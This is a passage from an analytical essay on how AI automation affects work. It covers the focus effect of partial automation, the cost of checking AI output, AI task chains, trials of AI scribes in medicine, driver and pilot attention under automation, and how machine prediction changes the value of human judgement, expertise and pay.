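A manager might have four equal tasks: scheduling, budgeting, hiring and negotiating. If a machine takes over the scheduling, she has a third more time for each of the other three, so the quality of each rises by a factor of 4/3. This gain is called the focus effect. Because the qualities multiply, the three gains together raise output by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.37. Output therefore rises if the machine's scheduling is more than 1/2.37, or about 42 per cent, as good as hers was. A machine half as good at scheduling as she was would still raise her output by about 19 per cent.

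The effect changes as machines take over more of the job. The next table shows the manager's output as a multiple of what she produced when she did everything herself, for three levels of machine quality relative to her own.

| Tasks automated | Machine half as good | Machine 80 per cent as good | Machine equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 1.19 | 1.90 | 2.37 |
| Two | 1.00 | 2.56 | 4.00 |
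| Three | 0.50 | 2.05 | 4.00 |
| Four | 0.06 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

When three of the manager's four tasks are automated, she spends her whole day on the fourth and does it four times as well as before. If a machine that only matched her old standard then took over the fourth task, output would fall by three-quarters. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, partial automation can therefore make the person's remaining work more valuable and raise pay.

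The table also illustrates their finding that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none. Suppose a machine as good as the manager costs 1.45 times her original output for each task. One machine would leave the firm with 2.37 − 1.45 = 0.92, worse than having no machine. Two would leave it with 4.00 − 2.90 = 1.10, which is better than either. An analyst who considered the tasks one at a time would wrongly conclude that automation does not pay.

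The size of the focus effect depends on how much quality improves with time. A manager with four times as long to negotiate is unlikely to negotiate four times as well. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the machine has to reach about 65 per cent of her former quality rather than 42 per cent. In some tasks, extra time may add nothing once the person has done them properly.

The focus effect also requires the worker to spend the freed time on the remaining tasks, but *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that users of generative AI spent a slightly larger share of their working hours on leisure. There will also be no focus effect if the employer fills the time with more cases, as the insurer in the claims office could.

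Multiplication also makes bad automation more harmful. In an O-ring job, a machine that does its task very badly lowers the value of everything the worker does well. If output were the sum of the task qualities, a poor machine could do no damage, because the worker would still put the same total hours into the other tasks.

Gans applies the idea to judgement. He suggests that a radiologist relieved of routine triage can spend more time on difficult diagnoses, and that a lawyer freed from document review can take more care over strategy. He uses these examples to illustrate the mechanism and doesn't measure how much diagnosis or strategy improved. In his model, judgement is another task that improves with more time. That seems reasonable for diagnosing, since a doctor with more time can take a fuller history or consult a colleague, but less so for valuing, which may take no time at all.

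### Adding the time spent on checking

In the O-ring model, the worker spends no time on a task once a machine does it. This assumption fits a payment kiosk but not an AI system that drafts contracts, because somebody usually has to read the drafts. A simple extension, which is not in Gans and Goldfarb's version as Imas sets it out, counts the time the worker spends checking the machine's output.

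Suppose that the manager checks the machine's schedule, and that checking takes a fraction f of the time she used to spend on scheduling. She now has (4 − f)/4 of her day for the other three tasks. To break even, the machine's quality relative to hers, counted after any corrections she makes, has to be

(3/(4 − f))³

| Time spent checking, compared with doing the task | Quality needed to break even |
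|---|---|
| None | 42 per cent |
| A quarter as long | 51 per cent |
| Half as long | 63 per cent |
| Just as long | 100 per cent |
| One and a half times as long | 173 per cent |

If checking the machine's work takes the manager as long as the task did, she has no more time for her other work than before, and the focus effect disappears. The machine then has to do the task as well as she did just to keep output the same.

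The checking time in the table is fixed, but the worker can choose it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute raises the chance of finding a mistake by less than the minute before. Suppose a mistake takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to correct, while a missed mistake takes up 110 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI system makes mistakes in more than 5 per cent of its outputs. If it makes them in 20 per cent, the worker should check each output for about seven minutes. If a better system makes them in 10 per cent, three and a half minutes is enough.

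In both cases, about 5 per cent of the outputs still contain a mistake when the worker passes them on. A more accurate system reduces checking time, which leaves more time for the other tasks, but it doesn't improve the quality of this one until the system's error rate falls below 5 per cent. Making mistakes easier to find does improve quality. If clearer references to the source documents halved the search time, the share of outputs passed on with a mistake would fall to 2.5 per cent.

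The model also shows why saved time is poor evidence of augmentation. A worker who trusts the system too much is never slower than one who checks for the right length of time, because the mistakes cause harm later, and often to someone else. An employer who recorded only how long the work took would conclude that AI had helped the careless worker more.

### Checking only the end of a chain

The argument so far assumes that a machine takes over some tasks and leaves people with the ones they do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt this. It argues that a firm may find it cheapest to automate even tasks that its workers do better than AI, because this saves the time they would otherwise spend checking the AI's output.

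Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building an analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. She could ask an AI system to draft the report, then read it. She could also ask it to find the data, build the analysis and draft the report in one go, and read only the report. They call this run of steps an AI chain. She does the first and last steps herself and checks the output of the fourth, but never sees what the AI system did in the second and third.

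If an attempt fails, she asks again until one succeeds. The expected time for a chain is therefore the time to request and check the final output, divided by the probability that every step succeeds. The table below takes the figures, in minutes, from an abstract three-step example by Demirer and colleagues and applies them to the three middle steps of the data scientist's work.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, including the check | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI alone on this step |
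|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the data | 25 | 25 | 95 per cent | 26.3 |
| Build the analysis | 6 | 3.5 | 30 per cent | 11.7 |
| Draft the report | 8 | 4 | 90 per cent | 4.4 |

If each step goes to whoever does it faster, the data scientist finds the data and builds the analysis, and AI drafts the report. This takes 35.4 minutes in total. If AI does all three steps as a chain, an attempt succeeds only 26 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so she needs about four attempts. But she spends only four minutes on each, requesting and checking the report, for a total of 15.6 minutes. The chain takes less than half as long, even though she is almost twice as fast as AI at building an analysis.

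The saving comes largely from the data. If she built the analysis herself, somebody would first have to spend 25 minutes either finding the data by hand or checking what AI had found. The chain avoids both. Demirer and colleagues prove that such a saving is possible however large the person's advantage at the middle step, provided AI is reliable enough at the steps around it. They also prove that if the costs of doing and checking the steps stay the same, making AI more reliable at any of the three steps never returns the middle one to the person.

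The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues consider two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, no chain is worthwhile and a person does all four steps by hand. If the two easier steps are adjacent, AI does both with one check at the end, and the total time falls from 28 to about 24. The list of tasks is the same in both cases, which supports Dekker and Woods's objection to deciding task by task what to automate.

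This is a more serious problem for the specialisation argument than a machine that works badly. The data scientist has fewer tasks, and she may use the time saved to define better questions. But her employer has removed the step she was good at, where she might have noticed something odd in the data. She now has to judge a report without having seen how AI produced it.

The calculation depends heavily on how long that last check takes. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a report takes the same effort whether AI only drafted it or also built the analysis behind it. They note that their argument still holds if each step added to a chain requires some extra checking, as long as that checking takes less time than the step would have taken separately. In the example, the three-step chain would lose its advantage over assigning each step to the faster party if the final check took about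 nine minutes instead of four.

They also assume that the data scientist recognises every failed attempt, which is demanding when about three attempts in four fail. If she overlooked one failure in ten, more than a fifth of the reports she accepted would be wrong. A fluent report can easily hide a mistake in the analysis. Chains look cheap partly because the model leaves out the cost of undetected errors, which is central to *Counting the Bandages*.

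Over a longer period, firms can also change which tasks make up a job. Becker and Murphy's coordination costs are here the time it takes one worker to hand work over to another. In Demirer and colleagues' example, a professor wipes the board even though a cheaper worker could do it, because fetching one in the middle of a lecture would cost more than the professor's time. AI could make jobs narrower by making these hand-overs quicker, for instance by summarising what the previous worker did. It could also make jobs broader, because a worker needs only enough skill to check the end of each chain and can therefore cover more of them. The model does not predict which effect will be larger, so it gives no general reason to expect automation to turn people into specialists.

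To see whether firms use AI in chains, Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation, with Anthropic's records of which tasks people use its Claude models for. O\*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model order them. Tasks done with AI tended to sit next to each other, in runs that averaged 1.45 tasks. This was longer than in any of the random arrangements they tried, but most "chains" were still single tasks. In a separate collection of business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves, runs averaged 1.16 tasks, again longer than chance would produce.

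A task was also more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it did. The difference was about 11 percentage points overall, and 4 to 6 points in comparisons of similar tasks or similar occupations. Even the smaller difference is substantial, because people used AI for only 13 per cent of the tasks in O\*NET. Tasks two places away made no clear difference in these closer comparisons. Evidence on whole workflows was mixed. People used AI less in business processes where the tasks suited to it were scattered, but there was no detectable link in the O\*NET occupations.

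Demirer and colleagues stress that these are associations. Neighbouring tasks may share features that make AI useful for both. The data also do not distinguish steps that ran unchecked inside a chain from steps whose output a person reviewed, or record how well people would have done the same steps. They are good evidence that the use of AI for one task depends on its neighbours, but so far the case that firms are already giving AI work that their employees do better rests on the model.

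## Whether removing distractions improves the work that remains

The focus effect comes from having more time for the remaining tasks, but automation might also help people attend to those tasks better. Routine work interrupts more important work and tires people, so they should pay closer attention to what matters once a machine does the routine work. For example, a doctor who types during an appointment is looking at a screen when she could be looking at the patient. If she finishes her notes at home instead, she may start the next day tired.

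The argument depends on three claims: the machine frees time or attention, the person spends it on the remaining task, and the person's decisions improve as a result. Each can be true without the next. A doctor who saves 20 minutes a day might go home earlier or see another patient. Or she might listen to each patient more carefully and still make the same diagnoses. Most of the evidence is about saved time, but people often cite it as though it showed better decisions.

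### AI note-taking for doctors

Note-taking is a favourable case for the argument because it interrupts doctors, and the rest of their work needs plenty of judgement. An AI scribe is software that records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Physicians using Nabla cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5 per cent compared with the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 per cent). Those using DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7 per cent, which could easily be chance. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, which probably kept the savings small.

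The physicians' own reports were more favourable. On a task-load scale from 0 to 400, the DAX Copilot group improved by about 40 points relative to the control group and the Nabla group by about 32, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. DAX Copilot seems to have relieved physicians at least as much as Nabla did, without saving them any measurable time. It may have spared them the effort of listening and typing at once, which would free attention even if the note took as long to finish. But the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who get a tool they were hoping for may report feeling better whether or not it helps.

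*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial with 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the University of Wisconsin. They received an ambient AI scribe in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day, after the researchers excluded a few extreme values. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56 to 35 per cent. Work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes, but this result was no longer statistically significant without the extreme values.

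A third randomised trial, a crossover comparison of two scribes, also found less burnout and less time spent on notes, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*. However, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, which reviewed 13 studies of scribes, most of them not randomised, found less certain results. It estimated that scribes modestly reduce documentation time overall, but the confidence interval runs from a large reduction to a moderate increase. Even the claim that scribes free time is therefore only fairly well supported.

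Neither the Los Angeles nor the Wisconsin trial measured whether doctors made better decisions. The Wisconsin outcomes included task load, trust in AI, how many notes practitioners finished the same day and whether patients had a follow-up within two weeks. The researchers also assessed the quality of the notes and found that billing codes matched the documentation better when the scribe had drafted it. But a note can accurately record a wrong diagnosis. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the Los Angeles researchers called for longer studies that measure the quality of care.

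There is some evidence that AI scribes help clinicians focus on patients. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten of the practitioners, who used the scribe in most of their visits and said they focused more on the patient. Twenty patients also described their clinicians as more attentive, but the team had invited 856, and those who agreed to an interview may not be typical. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians before and after 30 days with a scribe. They reported being better able to focus on patients, but the study had no control group.

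A physician quoted in UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection* says that doctors with a lighter mental load have more energy for small improvements, such as ordering laboratory tests further ahead of a visit. Researchers could easily count such orders. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation fell from 36 to 11 per cent of the time in simulated visits, but the visits were not significantly shorter. Most of the saved time therefore seems to have stayed in the appointment, though some of it went on correcting the AI scribe's draft. A similar experiment could record whether doctors with more time to listen diagnosed the patient correctly more often, since researchers know a simulated patient's condition in advance.

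In ordinary practice, clinicians who use AI scribes spend some of the time they save on seeing more patients. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports a comparison of 8,581 clinicians, about a fifth of whom had adopted a scribe. Adopters spent less time on documentation and saw about half an extra patient a week. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports no significant difference between adopters and other clinicians in work on patient records outside normal hours. The clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. The increase in visits is far smaller than expected under Woods's law of stretched systems, which states that organisations use up every improvement, but hospitals have not had these tools for long.

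### Watching a car drive

A doctor who no longer writes notes still has to answer the patient in front of her, but a driver whose partially automated car steers and controls its own speed has much less to do. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. If removing routine work improves attention, this driver should watch for hazards better than one who also has to steer.

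*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare partially automated with manual driving. It found almost no difference in mental workload (0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15). But drivers using partial automation looked less at the road and more at other things, by about half a standard deviation. This shift appeared both in simulators and on real roads, and the analysis found no sign that journals had published only the studies that showed it.

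Drivers also did slightly more of other things, such as texting or adjusting the radio, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It came mainly from three groups of drivers in simulators, while the seven groups on real roads showed no clear difference. But most of the road studies had a researcher watching the driver or restricted phone use, so they may underestimate what people do alone.

Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers regulate their own workload. A driver turns the radio down at a difficult junction and picks up a phone at a red light. When the car takes over the steering, supervising it is dull, and the driver looks for something else to do. This would explain why workload stays level while attention drifts. Another possible explanation is that supervising an unfamiliar system is hard work in itself. The usual behavioural test, in which drivers respond to a signal every few seconds,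 cannot separate the two, because a slow response may mean that drivers are either overloaded or bored.

Drivers rated automated driving as clearly less demanding than manual driving when they had a second task in both modes, but rated the two about the same when they had no second task. Automation seems to free some capacity, but drivers notice it only when they have another use for it. They can use some of that capacity to watch the road. In one simulator study that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, drivers with automation spent longer than manual drivers looking at cues to what the traffic would do next, although they also spent longer on an unrelated task.

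These results don't measure how well drivers dealt with hazards, and a short glance away is often harmless. They still count against a simple version of the argument that removing distractions improves the work that remains. Steering gave drivers a constant reason to look at the road and was never a distraction from driving. The car took over the steering and left drivers to watch the road, which is the part of driving that people find hardest to keep up.

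### What pilots think about

Researchers can't tell what a driver is thinking about from where she looks, so Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, asked pilots about their thoughts directly. Eighteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator towards New York. Every two minutes, an experimenter had them classify their current thought as being about the task at hand, a broader matter such as planning ahead, or something unrelated to the flight, such as dinner. The pilots chose between two levels of automation. At the higher level, the computer worked out when to descend and managed height and speed. At the lower level, the pilots did that planning themselves.

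| Situation (number of answers) | Task at hand | Broader flight matters | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation (24) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation (120) | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing the assigned height or speed (28) | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting it (116) | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation's controls (43) | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off the controls (101) | 24% | 52% | 25% |

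The top two rows are some of the best evidence for the argument. With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, and their minds did not wander more. The bottom two rows are evidence against it. When pilots took their hands off the controls, thoughts about the immediate task fell by the same 23 percentage points, but unrelated thoughts rose by that amount and planning did not increase.

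The pilots chose their own level of automation, which weakens the favourable comparison. Pilots tend to avoid the higher level when they expect air traffic control to change its instructions, and that expectation could keep their minds on the immediate task. There were also only 24 answers at the lower level. Casner and Schooler did not test how well pilots understood their situation, and they warn that some of the "broader" thoughts may have been about getting the automation to work.

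Their next experiment, *Vigilance impossible* (2015), did measure performance. Sixteen pilots monitored a simulated flight and had to call out as the aircraft neared each assigned altitude. They missed 35 of 142 callouts (25 per cent). Pilots who were talking or operating equipment when a callout was due made it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for pilots who were doing neither. This supports the premise that interruptions damage the work they interrupt.

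But 20 of the 35 misses happened when nothing was interrupting the pilot. Even if removing every interruption had raised the rate for all callouts to 82 per cent, pilots would still have missed about 18 per cent of them. That estimate is probably optimistic, since a pilot with no interruptions has more time to daydream. When the experimenter asked, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 36 per cent of the time. They tended to save these thoughts for times when no altitude callout was due, but when callouts followed one another without a break, their minds still wandered and they missed some.

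In Leachman's *Mission Impossible?* (2015), Casner concludes that watching a computer work is "a job for a robot". Fitts and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 1951. Sharpe (2025) goes further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, arguing that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people. However, few jobs require perfect attention, and designers can give people breaks or a second check.

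### What office workers do with the time

Office workers have more choice than pilots over how they use saved time, so they are a better test of whether people spend it on the work that remains. Email is a typical distraction, and *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) tested what happens when AI reduces it. The researchers randomly chose which of 7,137 workers at 66 firms received Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for email, meetings and documents. Workers had been spending nearly 12 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours, and by an estimated 3.6 hours for regular users.

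Regular users also gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, which the researchers call concentration time. The measure shows only that a worker was not using email, so although the gain appears to fit the argument, someone who spent the half-hour reading the news would count as concentrating. The researchers found no change in how long people spent in meetings or how many documents they completed. Regular users spent about 50 minutes less a week on email outside working hours, so part of the benefit was probably rest.

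The researchers think people changed the parts of their work that they could change alone, such as how they handled email. Shortening meetings or taking on more documents requires colleagues to agree, and few of these workers' colleagues had Copilot. Most of the data also come from the first year in which firms widely used generative AI, and working habits may have changed since.

A more recent study found that people filled the time with new work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months in 2025. They observed work there two days a week and held about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school reports that employees worked faster, took on a broader range of tasks and worked more hours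 of the day, often without being asked. A passage of the researchers' article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how some wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, or ran several AI agents at once.

AI took over routine work that had distracted these employees, but keeping track of several agents then divided their attention, much as a radio call divides a pilot's. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how common this is. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* found that people gained extra leisure. Together, the two findings show that people do not automatically spend the time they save on their remaining work.

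People may also slow down. In *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation*, a laboratory experiment on two-stage projects, participants with a robot partner took longer over their own part than those with a human partner, although whole projects finished sooner. The researchers had expected the opposite. They found that participants who cared about others worked harder when another person was depending on them. By contrast, the supermarket cashiers who scanned faster when they didn't have to take payments still had a customer waiting.

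### What routine tasks provide

A routine task takes up a person's attention, but it may also keep them informed. *Thoughts in Flight* cites an experiment in which pilots with advanced navigation equipment lost track of where they were. A pilot who navigates by hand has to know the aircraft's position. In a follow-up study, pilots no longer lost track when they talked, even briefly, about their position and destination, so they did not need to take back the whole task of navigating.

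Writing a medical note might work in a similar way. A doctor who has to put a case into words may notice a symptom that does not fit, but might miss it when reading a fluent draft. This concern is plausible and is a reason to measure the accuracy of diagnoses as well as the time spent on notes, but the trials so far did not look for this effect.

Routine tasks can also give people a rest from harder ones. Casner and Schooler cite laboratory evidence that brief mental breaks help people stay vigilant. The pilots in their own study did not get worse at monitoring over flights of about 16 minutes, although people in laboratory studies often do within that time. This was probably because other duties kept interrupting the pilots' monitoring. The interruptions that made pilots miss particular callouts may therefore also have kept them alert.

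This objection looks weak for doctors. They reported less exhaustion when they no longer had to write notes, and they should have reported more if writing notes had been a rest. Cashiers also found payments the more stressful part of their job. But an employer cannot tell from a job description which tasks people find restful, and may have to ask.

### When removing a task sharpens attention

How much a task distracts from other work depends more on its timing than on how dull it is. A doctor's typing during an appointment competes directly with listening to the patient, as a pilot's radio call competes with watching the altimeter. Work that people can put off until a quiet moment distracts them much less. Automating such work may still leave them less tired, but their decisions would improve only if they used the time saved for rest or for the harder work.

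The work that remains also has to hold a person's attention. Talking with a patient does this naturally, but watching a screen that nearly always shows the right altitude does not. When the remaining work is monitoring, Casner and Schooler suggest giving pilots specific procedures for doing it actively, or having the automation give them small tasks when all is going well. This deliberately reintroduces some interruptions, which the designer has to prevent from occurring when a pilot needs to act.

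Removing distractions can improve the remaining work only if employers let people spend the saved time on it. A clinic that adds a patient for every 20 minutes its doctors save may treat more people, which can be a good use of the time, but it should not expect better decisions about each patient.

Finally, the machine's output must need less attention than the task did. Physicians in the Los Angeles trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians on the same recorded visits and found that the scribes wrote consistently worse notes (*AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*). The researchers advise doctors to treat every AI-written note as a draft. A scribe removes a distraction if the doctor can correct the draft in a minute, while she still remembers the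 conversation, but not if she has to go through it line by line in the evening.

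## When human judgement becomes worth more

A machine can also make a person's judgement more valuable by giving them better information, even if it gives them no extra time or attention. Economists call two things complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. The optimistic view of AI at work depends on machine prediction and human judgement being complements.

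### Cheap prediction and valuing

Agrawal and colleagues argue that prediction complements valuing, or deciding what outcomes are worth. Without a prediction, people have to make the same choice in every situation, so much of what they know about their own values goes unused. A prediction lets them adapt their choice to the situation.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. A patient has one of two equally likely diseases and can either have an operation or wait. Waiting is worth 0. For each disease, the operation is worth either +10 or −14 to this patient, depending on how they weigh a longer life against the after-effects. +10 and −14 are equally likely, and the value for one disease is independent of the value for the other.

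| What the doctor knows | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Neither the disease nor the patient's values | 0 |
| The disease only | 0 |
| The patient's values only | 2.5 |
| Both | 5 |

A doctor who doesn't know the patient's values expects operating to be worth −2, so the patient waits. Predicting the disease doesn't change this, because the operation is still worth −2 on average. If the doctor works out the patient's values but not the disease, operating makes sense only if it is worth +10 for both diseases. This happens a quarter of the time, for an expected gain of 2.5. If the doctor knows both, the patient has the operation whenever it is worth +10 for the disease they have. This happens half the time, for an expected gain of 5. Predicting the disease therefore doubles the worth of knowing the patient's values.

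A prediction adds more to the value of judgement as the situation becomes more complicated. Without a prediction, knowing the patient's values is worth about 1.6 when there are four equally likely diseases and about 0.7 when there are ten. With a prediction, it is worth 5 however many diseases there are. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' point that people facing complex situations without a prediction tend to fall back on a default that is acceptable on average.

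The example assumes that valuing outcomes takes no time. In Agrawal and colleagues' model it does take time, and whether prediction and judgement are complements or substitutes depends on how much. If valuing is very slow, people take the safe option with or without a prediction. If it is moderately slow, a prediction spares them from thinking about situations that never arise, and the two are complements. But someone who values outcomes very quickly can think through every situation in advance. A further improvement in their judgement then helps them more without a prediction than with one, so the two become substitutes.

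### Which judgement gains

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found a more important exception. They considered a person who notices opportunities and costs that are missing from the data. Better prediction makes it more valuable to notice the hidden costs and less valuable to notice the hidden opportunities.

Suppose a loan to a small business earns the lender 10 if the business does well and loses 14 if it does badly, with equal chances. Without a prediction, the lender expects to lose 2 and refuses. Occasionally, a loan to a successful business has a further consequence that only an alert loan officer would notice. The borrower may bring in other customers, which earns the lender an extra 12, or an existing client may leave because of the loan, which costs the lender 12. The table shows the average gain from noticing such a consequence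 when there is one.

| | No prediction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden opportunity | 4 | 0 |
| Hidden cost | 0 | 1 |

Without a prediction, the lender refuses by default, so only good news can change its decision. With a prediction, it lends to every business that will do well unless there is bad news. An officer equally good at noticing good and bad news would then be worth less than before. In the model, such all-round judgement becomes worth more only if the possible loss is more than twice the possible gain, and here the loss is 14 and the gain is 10. A good machine instead raises the worth of an officer who can tell when to reject its recommendation, a skill closer to checking than to valuing.

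Judging how much each outcome matters can also become less useful when predictions are nearly certain. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a bank that knows a card payment is fraudulent refuses it. The bank needs to know how much worse it is to pay a thief than to turn away an honest customer only when it is unsure about the payment. A better fraud detector therefore leaves fewer payments for which that comparison matters.

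A person's attention is also limited. Agrawal and colleagues model a manager who judges each kind of decision less well as she oversees more kinds. She does best to concentrate on those with the largest hidden consequences and leave the rest to the machine, including some she would decide better. She can formally overrule the machine on the decisions she leaves to it but never does, so it has what they call "real authority". If decisions with large hidden consequences become more common, she concentrates on fewer kinds. Her judgement is then worth more wherever she uses it, but the machine replaces it over a wider range of decisions.

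### When the machine predicts the valuation

Agrawal and colleagues still assumed that only people could do the valuing, but they saw how that might change. Each time a loan officer refuses a recommended loan because of a hidden cost, the machine gains data. With enough refusals, it can predict when the officer would object, and its predictions start to replace the officer's judgement.

In the operation example, suppose the machine identifies the disease and also predicts the patient's values, perhaps from the choices of similar patients. If it is right with probability p, following its advice to operate gives 10p − 14(1 − p) on average, and it gives that advice half the time. A doctor who works out the patient's true values still achieves 5 on average.

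| Accuracy about the patient's values | Machine alone | Added by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | 5 |
| 70 per cent | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 90 per cent | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 per cent | 5 | 0 |

These numbers are also illustrative, but they show how the same technology can first make human judgement more valuable and then remove its value. Judgement may also stop being worthwhile well before the machine is perfect. If asking about the patient's values costs 1.5, a clinic that counts only these gains and costs would stop asking once the machine's accuracy passed 87.5 per cent.

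The calculation overstates the doctor's contribution because it assumes that the doctor never misreads the patient. A doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time would add only about 0.2 to a machine that is equally accurate, even if the two made their mistakes independently.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest several reasons why machines may not get that far. Some events are too rare to learn from, and people may refuse to share the data. Employees also have little reason to train a machine that will take their jobs, and some may sabotage the training. Patients may also want to make the choice themselves, which the model leaves out. That would be a reason to keep asking them even if a machine could predict their values perfectly.

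### Expertise and pay

So far, the worth of judgement has meant how much it improves a decision. People's pay for their judgement also depends on how many others could do the same work. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) bases its account of automation on this scarcity.

They rank tasks by how much expertise each requires, and assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do all the easier ones. A job combines tasks of different difficulty, and each worker has to be able to do every task that machines don't. Automating the tasks that need the least expertise leaves a job that fewer people qualify for, so pay rises and employment falls. Automating the tasks that need the most expertise opens the job to more people, so employment rises and pay falls. These changes are relative to other occupations.

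Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost routine work to computers. The accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. The inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking stock against specifications and working out prices, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
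| Their average hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Their average hourly pay, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To see whether the pattern was general, they studied 303 American occupations over the same period. They compared official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018, and scored the expertise of each task by its vocabulary. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary writing and appears mainly in one field, such as masonry or ornithology.

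The results went in the predicted directions. For a given change in the number of tasks, a rise in required expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with just under 2 per cent higher pay and about 5 per cent lower employment. That is a big rise in expertise, since the average occupation's rose by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to grow in both pay and employment. By itself, the change in expertise accounts for only about 3.5 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations, and about 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth.

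Autor and Thompson then tried to isolate the effect of automation. They calculated how the expertise each job required would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. These calculated changes predicted what happened to pay. They did not clearly predict employment until Autor and Thompson left out four occupations that had shrunk sharply, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They argue that these cases violate the model's assumption that every job contains some tasks no machine can do. Leaving them out is a fair way to test the model on the jobs it describes, but people who fear that machines will take over their whole job can then take little reassurance from it.

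Average pay in an occupation can also rise without anyone getting a raise, if the lowest-paid workers leave. Autor and Thompson write in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that harder work "winnows out less expert workers". Their data were not precise enough to separate this effect from higher pay for those who stayed.

Who gains within an occupation can change as the machine improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models jobs with two tasks in which people use a machine only if it is better than they are. Suppose a lawyer's output is the square root of the product of her skill at analysing cases and her skill at explaining them to clients. One lawyer has skills of 9 and 4, so her output is 6, and another has skills of 4 and 1, so her output is 2. A machine with a skill of 9 at analysis helps only the weaker lawyer, whose output rises to 3, and the gap between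 them narrows from 4 to 3. A machine with a skill of 25 at analysis helps both, raising their outputs to 10 and 5, and the gap widens to 5.

Once the machine analyses better than either lawyer, the lawyers differ only in how well they explain. Generative AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in seven of the ten experiments that Benzell and Myers list, and widened it in the other three. The finding that AI helps novices most may therefore not hold for better systems.

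### Whether demand grows

Autor and Thompson mention another possible reason for the fall in accounting clerks' employment. Computers may have let fewer clerks produce all the bookkeeping that employers wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand always responds strongly to lower prices.

Imas uses an example to show that the effect of higher productivity on jobs depends on demand. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, then become able to make ten each. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If the price falls and customers buy far more, the firm hires more workers.

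Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. In the simplest case, labour is the only cost and the firm passes all its savings on to customers. If productivity rises by a factor A, employment then changes by a factor of

A^(ε − 1)

The next table applies this to ten workers whose productivity doubles.

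| Elasticity of demand | Sales, compared with before | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 7 |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 14 |

The claims office is probably near the top of this table, since settling claims more cheaply does not cause more accidents. Legal advice may be nearer the bottom if many people go without it because of the price.

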